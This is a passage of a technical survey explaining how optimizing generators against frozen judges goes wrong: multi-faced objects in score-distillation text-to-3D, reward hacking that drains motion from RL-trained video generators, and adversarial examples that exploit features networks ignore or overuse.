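Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, derived this from the mathematics of the method. Score distillation is meant to make two distributions match. One, q, contains the noisy pictures of the object from camera c, and the other, p, contains the noisy pictures that the image model generates for the prompt. KL divergence measures the mismatch and is zero when the two are identical. With Ω(t) as a weight for the noise level, the objective to minimize is

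J = average over c and t of [ Ω(t) · KL( q(x_t | c) ‖ p(x_t | prompt) ) ].

The divergence has two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of log p over pictures from q) − (entropy of q).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It normally keeps q from collapsing onto the single most probable picture, because a collapsed distribution has low entropy. But one object seen from one camera yields only one picture, so all the spread in q comes from the added noise. The noise level doesn't depend on the object, so the entropy is constant and only the log p term affects the optimization. The average over cameras is outside the divergence, so the objective is a sum of separate terms, each rewarding one view for being as probable as possible.

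Wang and colleagues prove this for SDS and for variational score distillation (VSD), the method used by the later generator ProlificDreamer. VSD trains a second image model on pictures of the object and tells it which camera took each one. The proof covers VSD when it optimizes one object at a time, but may not hold for several objects optimized together. In practice, the views are not completely independent, because they all show the same object. Neighboring cameras see much of the same surface, but a camera in front of a head and one behind it see almost no surface in common.

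### A dog with four faces

Hong, Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, write the log probability of an object as the sum of the log probabilities of its views. As an invented example, suppose four cameras surround a dog, and an image model gives front views a probability of 0.6, side views 0.3 and back views 0.1, wherever the camera is.

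| Object | What the four cameras see | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dog | Front, side, back, side | ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.3 + ln 0.1 = −5.22 |
| Dog with four faces | Front, front, front, front | 4 ln 0.6 = −2.04 |

The dog with four faces scores higher than the correct one and is 24 times as probable by this measure, so perfect optimization would produce it.

If the three kinds of picture were equally probable, both dogs would score −4.39, so the extra faces would no longer be an advantage. The correct dog would have no advantage either, because all 81 ways to assign three kinds of picture to four cameras would tie. Only four of the 81 give a correct dog, with one front, a back opposite it and a side view from each of the other two cameras. There is one such arrangement for each camera the dog could face. The outcome would depend on the starting point and on which shapes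 the 3D representation forms easily.

DreamFusion addressed this by adding "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on the camera angle. Suppose these prompts work well, so that the matching kind of picture gets 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The correct dog then scores 4 ln 0.8 = −0.89, and the dog with four faces scores ln 0.8 + 3 ln 0.1 = −7.13. Like requiring a left shoe first and a right shoe second, the prompts give each side its own target, so scoring the views separately is enough to favor the correct dog.

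But the prompt for each view has to make that view the most probable. If the prompt "back view" still leaves front views the most probable, the best-scoring dog has normal sides, a face in front and another behind, however well the other prompts work.

### Biased pictures and separate judging

Researchers have proposed two main causes of the Janus problem. Hong et al. and Armandpour et al. emphasize the image model's bias towards front views, which comes from its training pictures. Wang et al. emphasize that the method evaluates each view separately.

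The evidence for a front bias is fairly direct. When Armandpour and colleagues asked an image model for the back of a peacock, it drew the front. Hong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, drew the back view of a dog when asked. Adding "smiling" to make the prompt "back view of a smiling dog" produced a dog facing the viewer, since a smile is visible only from the front.

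In *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 images from LAION-2B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and sorted them by viewpoint with a classifier built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Front views clearly dominated. They also recorded the pictures the image model was pushing the object towards during optimization. Too many of these were front views, even when cameras were spread evenly. Moving more cameras behind the object is therefore not enough, because the image model may still push those views towards a face. The CLIP classifier may itself favor front views, and Zhang and colleagues call their survey of training images a pilot study.

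An experiment with flat images provides the best evidence that separate judging causes the extra faces. Wang and colleagues optimized one large image of an astronaut riding a horse while giving the image model only small random windows of it. SDS and VSD filled the image with duplicate subjects, because each window scored well when it contained its own astronaut. A flat image has no front or back, so a preference for faces can't explain the duplicates. Some bias is still involved, since captioned pictures usually show their whole subject and a window with only a horse's leg matches the caption poorly.

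Because each view is judged separately, repeating a face carries no penalty, and the front bias makes each repetition raise the score. Correcting only the bias would produce the 81-way tie in the example. Judging all four views together could prevent the extra faces even if the bias remained, because pictures of a real dog from four sides never show four faces.

### Correcting the bias

Several methods still judge each view separately but try to make the image model's corrections fit the camera's position. Hong and colleagues limit the size of each correction, because unusually large ones tend to add extra faces, beaks or horns. A tight limit also removes detail, so they loosen it during training. They also use a language model to identify and delete words from the prompt that conflict with the view, such as "smiling" in a back view.

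Armandpour and colleagues use negative prompts, which describe what a picture should not contain. When the camera is behind a dog, the negative prompt could be "front view of a dog". Subtracting its whole effect can remove the dog too, because the main prompt also describes a dog. Their method, Perp-Neg, treats the effect of each prompt as a direction and subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's effect that is at right angles to the main prompt's.

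For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues' method, structural energy-guided sampling (SEGS), generates 20 pictures labelled "back view" and chooses the three that best match the label. It then steers the image model's internal features towards those of the three pictures, without retraining the model. In tests of three generators on 124 prompts, SEGS reduced the share of objects with Janus failures from 73 to 64 percent for DreamFusion, from 68 to 56 percent for Magic3D, and from 58 to 48 percent for LucidDreamer.

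These gains are modest, and around half of the objects or more still failed. Some of the remaining failures had traces of eyes, ears or snouts where the front meets the side. Zhang and colleagues attribute these partly to their examples, which show only the back. These results are consistent with a bias that matters but is hard to remove completely. When views are judged separately, any side where the bias remains can grow a face.

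### Counting the faces

Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, ran a range of generators on the same 100 prompts, half of them about animals, and counted Janus failures by hand. The count included missing or extra body parts, such as a third ear, as well as extra faces. Reviewers also rated whether each object matched its text. The automatic measure of this match was whether CLIP, given a picture of the object, picked the right prompt from a list.

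| Generator | Janus failures | Rated a good match | CLIP picked the right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | 64% | 56% | 54% |
| ProlificDreamer | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| GSGEN | 66% | 64% | 76% |
| MVDream | 0% | 73% | 64% |

With only 100 prompts, the difference between DreamFusion with and without Perp-Neg could easily be due to chance. GSGEN starts from a rough shape made by a generator trained on 3D data, but two thirds of its objects still failed. MVDream, discussed below, judges several views together.

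The automatic CLIP measure is close to useless for finding extra faces. ProlificDreamer and GSGEN did better on it than MVDream, although most of their objects had Janus failures and none of MVDream's did. CLIP receives pictures one at a time, so it misses the same failures as the judge used in training. Poole and colleagues saw this too. The simplest version of DreamFusion got their highest CLIP result on pictures that showed only surface color, although it had produced a bulldog with several heads.

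Human ratings can also miss the problem if reviewers are asked a different question. Reviewers rated 72 percent of ProlificDreamer's objects a good match to the text, but 78 percent of the objects had Janus failures. If both figures describe the same 100 objects, at least 50 had a Janus failure and were still rated a good match.

Zhang and colleagues tried to build a better automatic measure. They render four sides of each object and use CLIP to compare each image with the words "front view", "side view" or "back view", without naming the object. The score improved a little whenever their method reduced Janus failures. But the measure ranked the three unmodified generators in the wrong order. DreamFusion had the most Janus failures and the best score, 32.9, while LucidDreamer had the fewest failures and the worst score, 30.2. The measure may help to compare two versions of one generator,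 but it can't replace a person who looks at the object from several sides. Fei and colleagues also considered reliable automatic detection difficult and left it for future work.

### Rewarding views for being different

Wang and colleagues' remedy restores the entropy that had dropped out of the objective. For a single camera, entropy is constant. But if the pictures from all cameras go into one collection, its entropy depends on the object, because a dog with four faces yields a less varied collection than a normal dog. Their method, entropic score distillation (ESD), therefore maximizes

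average log probability of the views + λ · entropy of the combined collection,

leaving out the weights for the noise level. The number λ sets how much variety counts, and at λ = 0 the method is the same as VSD.

To estimate the entropy's effect, ESD trains a second image model on pictures of the object as it develops. Sometimes this model learns which camera took the picture, and sometimes it doesn't. In the update formula, a mixture of its two predictions replaces the real noise:

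ε̂(z; prompt, t) − λ · ε̂₂(z; no camera) − (1 − λ) · ε̂₂(z; c).

Without the camera position, the second model learns what the object looks like across all views. If most views show a face, it learns that faces are common, and subtracting its prediction pushes each view away from showing one. The correction to each view therefore depends on the others. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler version without the camera-dependent term, but training became unstable.

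The experiments tested the methods on 120 prompts. An object passed if each side showed what it should and the object had no false details (such as a third ear on a panda), unrealistic colors, or large floating fragments. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Method | Prompts with a successful object |
|---|---|
| SDS | 15.00% |
| VSD | 19.17% |
| ESD | 55.83% |

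This large improvement is the most direct evidence that judging views separately matters, since ESD keeps the same frozen image model and changes how the views are scored together. The result is less impressive as a measure of reliability, because ESD failed on 44 percent of prompts even with three attempts at each. Its success rate for a single attempt is probably well below 56 percent. The failures may also include objects without the Janus problem, since an object could fail for its colors or floating fragments.

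Increasing variety reduced detail. For a statue of a dog reading the news on a phone, λ = 1 removed the extra faces but made the textures less realistic. A value around 0.5 gave the best balance.

In the four-camera example, with λ = 1 and the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this remedy makes the correct dog score higher (−0.27) than the dog with four faces (−0.51). But a dog with two faces, one side and one back scores higher still, at −0.09, because at λ = 1 the objective favors a set of views that matches the image model's own mix, which is 60 percent faces. The entropy term also measures which views appear but not where, so moving the dog's back to its left flank wouldn't change the score.

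Wang and colleagues report a failure of this kind with the prompt "a marble bust of a mouse". The image model drew mostly front views, and the bust made with Entropic Score Distillation (ESD) still had a mouse's face on the back and duplicate ears on the sides.

### Judging several views together

MVDream changes the judge itself. As Fei and colleagues explain, its developers modified Stable Diffusion so that it processes several pictures of the same object at once and knows the exact camera position for each. Inside the network, information passes between the pictures, so the correction for one view can depend on what the others show. The objective contains a joint probability,

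log p(x₁, …, x_N | prompt, c₁, …, c_N),

in place of a sum of separate ones. The developers trained the model on views of 3D objects from a collection called Objaverse, along with ordinary images from LAION.

MVDream had no Janus failures in the 100-prompt test. With a sample of that size, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent, but the difference from DreamFusion's 69 percent is far too large to be chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because MVDream adds joint judging, 3D training data and exact camera positions at once.

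Fei and colleagues' own generator has two stages. The first uses MVDream as the judge, and 1 percent of its objects had Janus failures. These objects lacked realism and variety, which Fei and colleagues attribute to the 3D training data. The second stage therefore adds corrections from ordinary Stable Diffusion, which judges each view separately, at half the weight of MVDream's. The share of objects for which CLIP picked the right prompt rose from 57 to 74 percent, and the pictures became more realistic, but Janus failures rose to 6 percent. This suggests that judging views separately reintroduced some extra faces, even though few objects had them at the start of the second stage.

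Joint judging has other limits. Reviewers rated 27 percent of MVDream's objects a poor match to their text, so consistent views don't guarantee the right object. The model compares only the views in each set, and views from outside can't show whether an object is hollow. It also depends on what its 3D training data contained. Zhang and colleagues warn that retraining image models on such data weakens fine textures and makes the models less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of object.

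### Generators trained on 3D objects

Many newer generators don't use score distillation. They learn from large collections of 3D objects and produce a new object directly, without a long optimization for every prompt. *OuroReward* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2.1. These generators learn from complete shapes, and real animals in the training data have one face, so this first stage of training doesn't reward extra faces.

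Developers also rely on partial views when they improve these generators with reinforcement learning. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the generator makes eight objects for each prompt, and a program renders six pictures of each object. A reward model scores the pictures for geometry, texture, overall quality and how well they match the prompt.

Cui and colleagues checked for reward hacking by scoring the results with evaluators not used in training. The table gives scores for Hunyuan3D-2.1 trained with a reward model called HyperScore. GRPO and DiffusionNFT are two standard reinforcement learning methods. The last column is for DiffusionNFT combined with Cui and colleagues' own techniques.

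| Evaluator | Before training | GRPO | DiffusionNFT | DiffusionNFT with OuroReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperScore (used in training) | 3.625 | 3.912 | 4.183 | 4.617 |
| Rank2Score | 4.151 | 4.120 | 4.156 | 4.276 |
| CLIPScore | 0.232 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| ImageReward | 0.519 | 0.498 | 0.554 | 0.745 |
| Uni3D | 0.265 | 0.259 | 0.267 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.897 | 6.590 | 6.863 | 7.337 |

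GRPO raised the training score and lowered all five of the others, which is consistent with reward hacking. In the same experiment on TRELLIS, four of the five other scores fell, but only slightly. In several of the examples that Cui and colleagues show, GRPO produced severely distorted shapes.

A higher training score didn't always mean more damage. DiffusionNFT raised HyperScore more than GRPO did, but lowered only one of the other scores. OuroReward raised HyperScore the most and improved all the other scores. It concentrates on one of the four qualities at a time instead of averaging them into one reward. It takes them in an order chosen to reduce conflicts between them, and moves on when progress levels off. A companion technique selects prompts of suitable difficulty. Cui and colleagues argue that with averaging, whichever quality is easiest to improve dominates training at the expense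 of the others, and their results support this. In one comparison, averaging improved the match to the text but gave some objects duplicate ears or missing parts.

The unused evaluators are a useful check but not an independent measure of the true value. Most of them also score rendered pictures, so they may miss the same flaws as HyperScore, and none counts extra faces. Cui and colleagues also had ten people rank objects for 300 prompts, and OuroReward with DiffusionNFT won 56 percent of the time. But the win rates cover only the four trained versions of the generator, so they don't establish that people preferred the winning version's objects to the untrained generator's.

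Unlike the picture-based evaluators, Uni3D scores the 3D shape itself, as a point cloud. When Cui and colleagues used it as the training reward for TRELLIS, the Uni3D score more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540, but the other evaluators' scores barely changed. Qwen3-VL's rose from 6.483 to 6.501 and Rank2Score's from 3.713 to 3.732. Training on Rank2Score, which receives only pictures, raised Qwen3-VL's score to 6.982. A judge with access to the whole shape can therefore still be a poor training reward if its score can rise a lot without the object improving much by any other measure.

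## Video experiments in which frames score well and motion disappears

Motion in a video consists of the differences between one frame and the next, so a judge that scores one frame at a time can't score motion. Playing the frames backwards or in random order leaves their average score unchanged, and freezing the video can raise it. Suppose four frames of a running dog score 6, 8, 7 and 5, the last because the dog is blurred. The average is 6.5, but a clip that repeats the second frame four times scores 8. Repeating a video's best frame always scores at least as well as the video itself. Motion may therefore change arbitrarily during optimization when all the frames score the same, and optimization may remove it when movement makes some frames look worse.

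### Rewarding fewer frames

Developers first used frame judges because they had no good judge of whole videos. In *InstructVideo*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a video generator on human preferences, but collecting enough preferences about videos was too expensive, so they used HPSv2, a reward model trained on human judgments of 430,000 image pairs. When they rewarded frames densely, motion became less continuous. They then divided each 16-frame video into four segments, rewarded one random frame from each, and gave frames near the middle more weight. Without the extra weight, objects twitched and colors jittered. The evidence for these effects is a handful of example videos, not a measurement of motion.

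In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an image judge called ImageReward to train a generator that produces a video in consecutive chunks. Their motion measure was more than ten percentage points lower when they rewarded randomly chosen frames than when they rewarded only the last frame. They attribute this to ImageReward, which assesses texture and the match to the text but has no information about how one frame leads to the next.

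A judge can do less harm when it receives less of the video, because extra frames give a frame judge no information about motion and add pressure for every frame to look good on its own. If only the last frame counts, freezing the earlier ones doesn't raise the score. This is a single comparison, and it changed both which frames earned a reward and how many, so it can't separate the two effects.

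### Higher scores and stiller videos

In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small video generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, with a newer image judge, HPSv3. Each video's reward was the average of its top 30 percent of frame scores. They measured motion with Dynamic Degree, which uses optical flow to estimate how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The table compares the untrained generator with three training methods.

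| Training method | HPSv3 (used in training) | Dynamic Degree | Motion Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

The more a method raised the frame score, the less motion its videos had. The last column comes from VideoAlign, which judges the whole video and scores motion quality separately. It gave its highest score to the generator whose videos had almost stopped moving. When Fu and colleagues trained directly on this score, it rose and Dynamic Degree fell again.

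Scoring frames separately therefore can't be the only cause. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, also found that rewards for human preference and visual quality can favor nearly static videos. *CoRe* (2026), which proposes retraining the judge alongside the generator, describes a run in which a frozen judge scored videos in the generator's compressed format. The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while Dynamic Degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78.

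### Slowed copies of the same video

Training changes many features of a video at once, so these runs don't show that the loss of motion itself raised the score. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the motion. The paper studied systems that edit existing videos according to instructions. If the instruction is to change a walking person's clothes, the person should still be walking afterwards.

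The researchers took 120 edited videos, 15 from each of eight editing systems, and made three altered copies of each, all as long as the original edit. Hold-2 keeps every second frame and shows it twice, hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. A judge then scored all four versions, and the researchers counted how often an altered copy scored highest.

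Their main judge was a composite score for how well the output followed the instruction, preserved the source video and stayed consistent over time. They also tested two learned video judges, VideoScore and VideoReward. VideoReward produced the VideoAlign scores above.

| Judge | An altered copy scored highest |
|---|---|
| Composite | 97% |
| Composite without the consistency term | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
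| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment only | 22% |

Three of the four candidates are altered copies, so a judge that ranked them at random would put one first 75 percent of the time. With 120 videos, random ranking would usually produce between about 67 and 83 percent. The overall results for VideoScore and VideoReward fall in this range, which suggests that these judges are largely insensitive to the change. The composite's 97 percent is far above the range and shows a preference for less motion. Without its consistency term, the composite put an altered copy first less often than random ranking would, but still in most cases.

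A judge with an overall figure near 75 percent can still be biased toward mild slowing. In direct comparisons with hold-2, VideoReward scored the original higher only 35 percent of the time, while VideoScore did so 58 percent of the time.

Human raters preferred the original videos to the fakes in 98 percent of votes, leaving out votes for "about the same". Li, Gao and colleagues collected 500 votes from 25 raters on 100 pairs of videos, and asked which video carried out the instruction better. Raters preferred the original to hold-2 in 96 percent of votes, to hold-4 in 98 percent, and every time to a third kind of fake, which applied the motion of an unrelated video to the first frame. The composite agreed with the majority of raters on only 32 percent of these pairs. The pairs came from just 30 source videos, but the gap is too wide to be due to the small sample.

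### Why judges accept less motion

The composite's consistency term does respond to motion, but in the wrong direction. Such terms penalize flicker by rewarding similarity between neighboring frames, so they also penalize movement. One version measures that similarity with an image network called DINO. Its average was 0.869 for the original edits, 0.919 for hold-2, 0.950 for hold-4 and exactly 1, the highest possible value, for frozen clips. Used alone, it ranked an altered copy first every time. The term resembles those scores in Cross and colleagues' proofs that cover every attribute but weigh some wrongly, and showing the judge more of the video wouldn't help.

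The learned judges have a different problem, which is closer to failing to detect a difference. Li, Gao and colleagues examined the internal features of their own base judge, built on a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features, to tell original edits from altered copies. It identified frozen clips with 96.2 percent accuracy, but its accuracy for hold-2 and hold-4 was only 52.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. After further training on examples of slowed videos, the judge still detected hold-2 only 47 percent of the time. A more complex classifier might find a signal that the linear probe missed, so the probe's result doesn't prove that the information is absent.

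Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gave frozen clips an average of 3.71, but hold-2 copies averaged 5.38 and the originals 5.29.

Developers often show judges only a sample of frames to save memory, so some judges may also never receive the evidence. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), for example, describes a frozen judge that receives 10 of the 49 frames in each clip. If a judge receives only frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, hold-2 and hold-4 look exactly like the original, because they change only the frames in between, which the judge doesn't see.

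More frames help with this problem, but a judge given many frames may still fail to use the relation between them. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested nine reward models and two general-purpose models on 1,000 pairs in which the altered video stuttered and another 1,000 in which its segments were out of order. VideoReward was the best reward model on both, scoring 71.6 percent on stuttering and 60.8 percent on order, compared with 93 and 100 percent for people. Giving the models as many frames as they could accept, instead of four, raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on stuttering but only 1.5 points on order.

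The two studies got opposite results for VideoReward. Its motion-quality score was higher for the original than for a stuttering copy 71.6 percent of the time in *IsoVRBench*, but higher for the original than for hold-2 only 11 percent of the time in Li, Gao and colleagues' test. The stuttering copies kept only 8 to 12 distinct frames, which may have made the jumps easier to detect. The videos also came from different generators. A judge's preference for less motion therefore seems to depend on the severity of the change and the kind of video, and may not carry over from one test to another.

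### What optimization did

A judge can prefer altered copies in a test yet do no harm in training if the generator never produces anything like them. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore optimized against several judges. They fine-tuned two video systems, UniVideo and CogVideoX-2b, by backpropagating from the judge through the last step of generation. The table shows how the amount of motion changed, and for UniVideo it covers only videos whose first edits contained real movement.

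| Reward used in fine-tuning | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware judge | +1% | +9% |

With the composite, UniVideo lost most of its motion while its match to the text improved, so someone who checked only the text match would have thought training was going well. But the same composite increased motion in CogVideoX-2b. The result therefore depends on both the judge's preference for stillness and which changes to a particular generator raise the score most easily. These changes can differ from the ones the researchers made by hand.

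The samples are small. The CogVideoX-2b results come from eight source videos. For UniVideo, the motion-aware judge preserved motion better than the composite on every source in the subset, with a reported p-value of 0.016. Six wins out of six would give that value, so the 61 percent figure probably comes from about six videos.

In another experiment, Li, Gao and colleagues left UniVideo unchanged and optimized the random noise from which it generates a single video. They first improved the video's appearance for 40 steps. For the next 80 steps they capped the appearance scores, so that only the consistency term could still raise the reward. Motion fell by 55 percent during those 80 steps, which is better evidence that the consistency term is responsible.

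Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss of motion, but the candidates in this test didn't resemble the deliberately slowed copies. A larger or more varied pool might have contained some that did.

All these results rely on measures of how much moves, not whether the movement is right. Fu and colleagues point out that Dynamic Degree also counts deformation as motion. A generator trained with one of their methods scored 58.26, well above the untrained generator's 48.61, but an example of its output shows characters losing their shape during a basketball game. The 19 percent increase in CogVideoX-2b may therefore not be an improvement. In Li, Gao and colleagues' 120 original edits, the amount of motion was almost uncorrelated with human quality ratings (−0.09).

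### A judge that receives the differences between frames

Simply adding a reward for movement could encourage shaking and distortion. Li, Gao and colleagues instead built a judge that receives information about motion and learns which motion to reject. For each frame, x_t, and the one after it, x_{t+1}, it receives

Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t),

the change in every pixel's color, with large changes compressed to lie between −1 and 1. A frozen clip gives zero everywhere. The judge combines these differences with the ordinary frames early in its network, so later layers can use both.

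Training used pairs of videos and the same exponential formula as an ordinary reward model. In some pairs, the original edit had to score higher than a slowed or frozen copy. In others, it had to score higher than a copy with fabricated motion, in which each frame was randomly shifted by up to 6 pixels and rotated by up to 2 degrees. These jittered copies contain plenty of movement but no coherent action. A third part of the training, the anchor, kept the scores for ordinary edits close to those of the earlier judge, which had learned from human quality ratings.

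Li, Gao and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of ordinary edits matched human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version of the judge | Detects hold-2 | Rejects fabricated motion | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fabricated-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
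| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

Without the frame differences as input, the judge couldn't detect mild slowing even though it trained on examples of it, which suggests that the missing input was a large part of the problem. Without the fabricated-motion examples, the judge detected slowing perfectly but was no better than chance at telling real movement from random shaking. The detection figures appear to rest on only 30 source videos, but these differences are large enough to be convincing.

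On the 120 edited videos, the complete judge never ranked an altered copy first. It had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, though with videos from a different editing system, so its results on unfamiliar alterations are more informative. On those, it favored the original in 91 percent of cases when the middle of the video froze, 100 percent when there were several short freezes, and 95 percent when blended frames slowed the whole video smoothly.

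The judge did worse on fakes that borrowed motion from another video, agreeing with the majority of raters 77 percent of the time. The movement in these fakes is coherent but wrong for the scene, and training on random shaking does little to prepare a judge to detect that. In fine-tuning, motion stayed close to its original level on both systems, as the earlier table shows. These runs were short, used only a few videos, and kept the judge frozen, so they don't establish how reliable the judge would remain under longer optimization.

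## Adversarial examples as a search for what a frozen network ignores

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a network err. Most are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers made the slowed and frozen videos in the previous section by hand, but they usually find adversarial examples by optimization.

### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000-pixel pictures, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is +1 for half of the pixels and −1 for the other half, and adds up the results. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below.

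A photograph of a dog scores −60. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the score for each pixel. The score rises by 100 to +40, and the classifier's output changes to "cat". A person would not notice the difference between the two images. If the changes were equally small but random, most of them would cancel and the score would typically move by about 1, so testing with random noise would not reveal the problem.

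The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Shuffling the brightness values among the 5,000 pixels with positive weights, and then among the 5,000 with negative weights, turns the dog into static but leaves the score at −60. The classifier receives every pixel, so this is an unregistered difference.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues name both failures in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A perturbation-based example changes the network's answer but would not change a person's, while an invariance-based example changes a person's answer but not the network's response.

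The judge's invariance by itself leads to drift, while optimization actively favors a change that raises the score without improving the content.

### Different pictures with the same response

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for invariance in real image classifiers by building one that can run backwards. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them (one per class) to choose an answer, and ignores the rest. No step loses information, so the full list determines the picture. They combined the 1,000 class numbers from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

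This network was about as accurate as ordinary ones. Its error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5 percent, compared with 24.7 to 30.4 percent for four comparison networks. A gradient search also found such pictures for ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, but there the responses matched only approximately.

The ignored numbers still contained information about the class, and a second classifier trained on them alone did better than the original. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. In one test, they added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit and used the pixel's position to indicate the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on these pictures, but it got 73.8 percent of the digits wrong when the researchers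 removed the pixel.

The remedy penalizes the network if a second classifier can predict the class from the ignored numbers. With this penalty, the invertible network misclassified 34.7 percent of the digits after the pixel was removed, down from 57.1 percent.

Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore more of the changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than classifiers without that training. The training makes a network give the same answer for every picture within a certain distance of the original. But a few pen strokes can turn a 1 into a 7, and a network that ignores all small changes will ignore those too.

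### Features that people don't use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explain the network's sensitivity differently. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network learns useful features whether or not people can perceive them.

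To test this, the researchers altered ordinary training pictures slightly, so that an existing network put each one in a different class. They labelled each altered picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
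|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 percent. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned the visible features would misclassify every dog in the test set as a cat. The networks must have learned something else from the alterations that also predicts the class of ordinary pictures.

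Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because only people regard the visible features as the proper ones. The result also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features. Replacing a judge with a similar one may therefore offer little protection.

The two accounts are compatible because Jacobsen and colleagues studied evidence that people use but networks ignore, and Ilyas and colleagues studied the reverse. They disagree more about what is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the network has learned to use too little of the evidence and that a better objective would make it use more. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network has done what it was trained to do, and that developers who want it to rely on the features people use must build that preference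 into training.

A non-robust feature can mislead a training judge whether or not the feature is genuine. In ordinary pictures, a faint texture may accompany dogs reliably enough to predict them. But an optimizer can add the texture without the dog, and the correlation that made the feature useful then disappears.

Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit irregular blind spots in one network. The division between human and machine features isn't perfectly sharp. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

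### A turtle classified as a rifle from most angles

Giving a judge random views of a picture does not make it safe from adversarial examples. Many adversarial pictures stop working when someone rotates them or photographs them from another angle, but *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that a search that includes random views can find pictures that keep working.

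One adversarial attack changed only the surface colors of a 3D object and kept its shape fixed. Each step rendered the object in many random poses, and the optimizer adjusted the colors to raise the frozen judge's average log probability for a chosen wrong class. A penalty kept the object's appearance close to the original. Apart from the penalty, this objective averages the judge's scores over views, as in score distillation.

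The researchers chose ten objects and 20 wrong classes for each, then tested each of the 200 altered objects in 100 new random poses. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 83.4 percent of poses and the right answer in 1.1 percent. For the unaltered objects, it was right in 68.8 percent. The researchers then printed two of the altered objects and photographed each 100 times while moving around it.

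| Printed object | Chosen wrong class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to be classified as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered to be classified as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. Wrong answers other than the attack's target were often related to it, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

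Random views help when the judge makes different errors in different views, because an object that fools it from one angle then loses points from the others, but not when it makes the same error in all of them. A majority vote over the judge's labels for nine random photographs of the turtle would give "rifle" about 99 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a single photograph.

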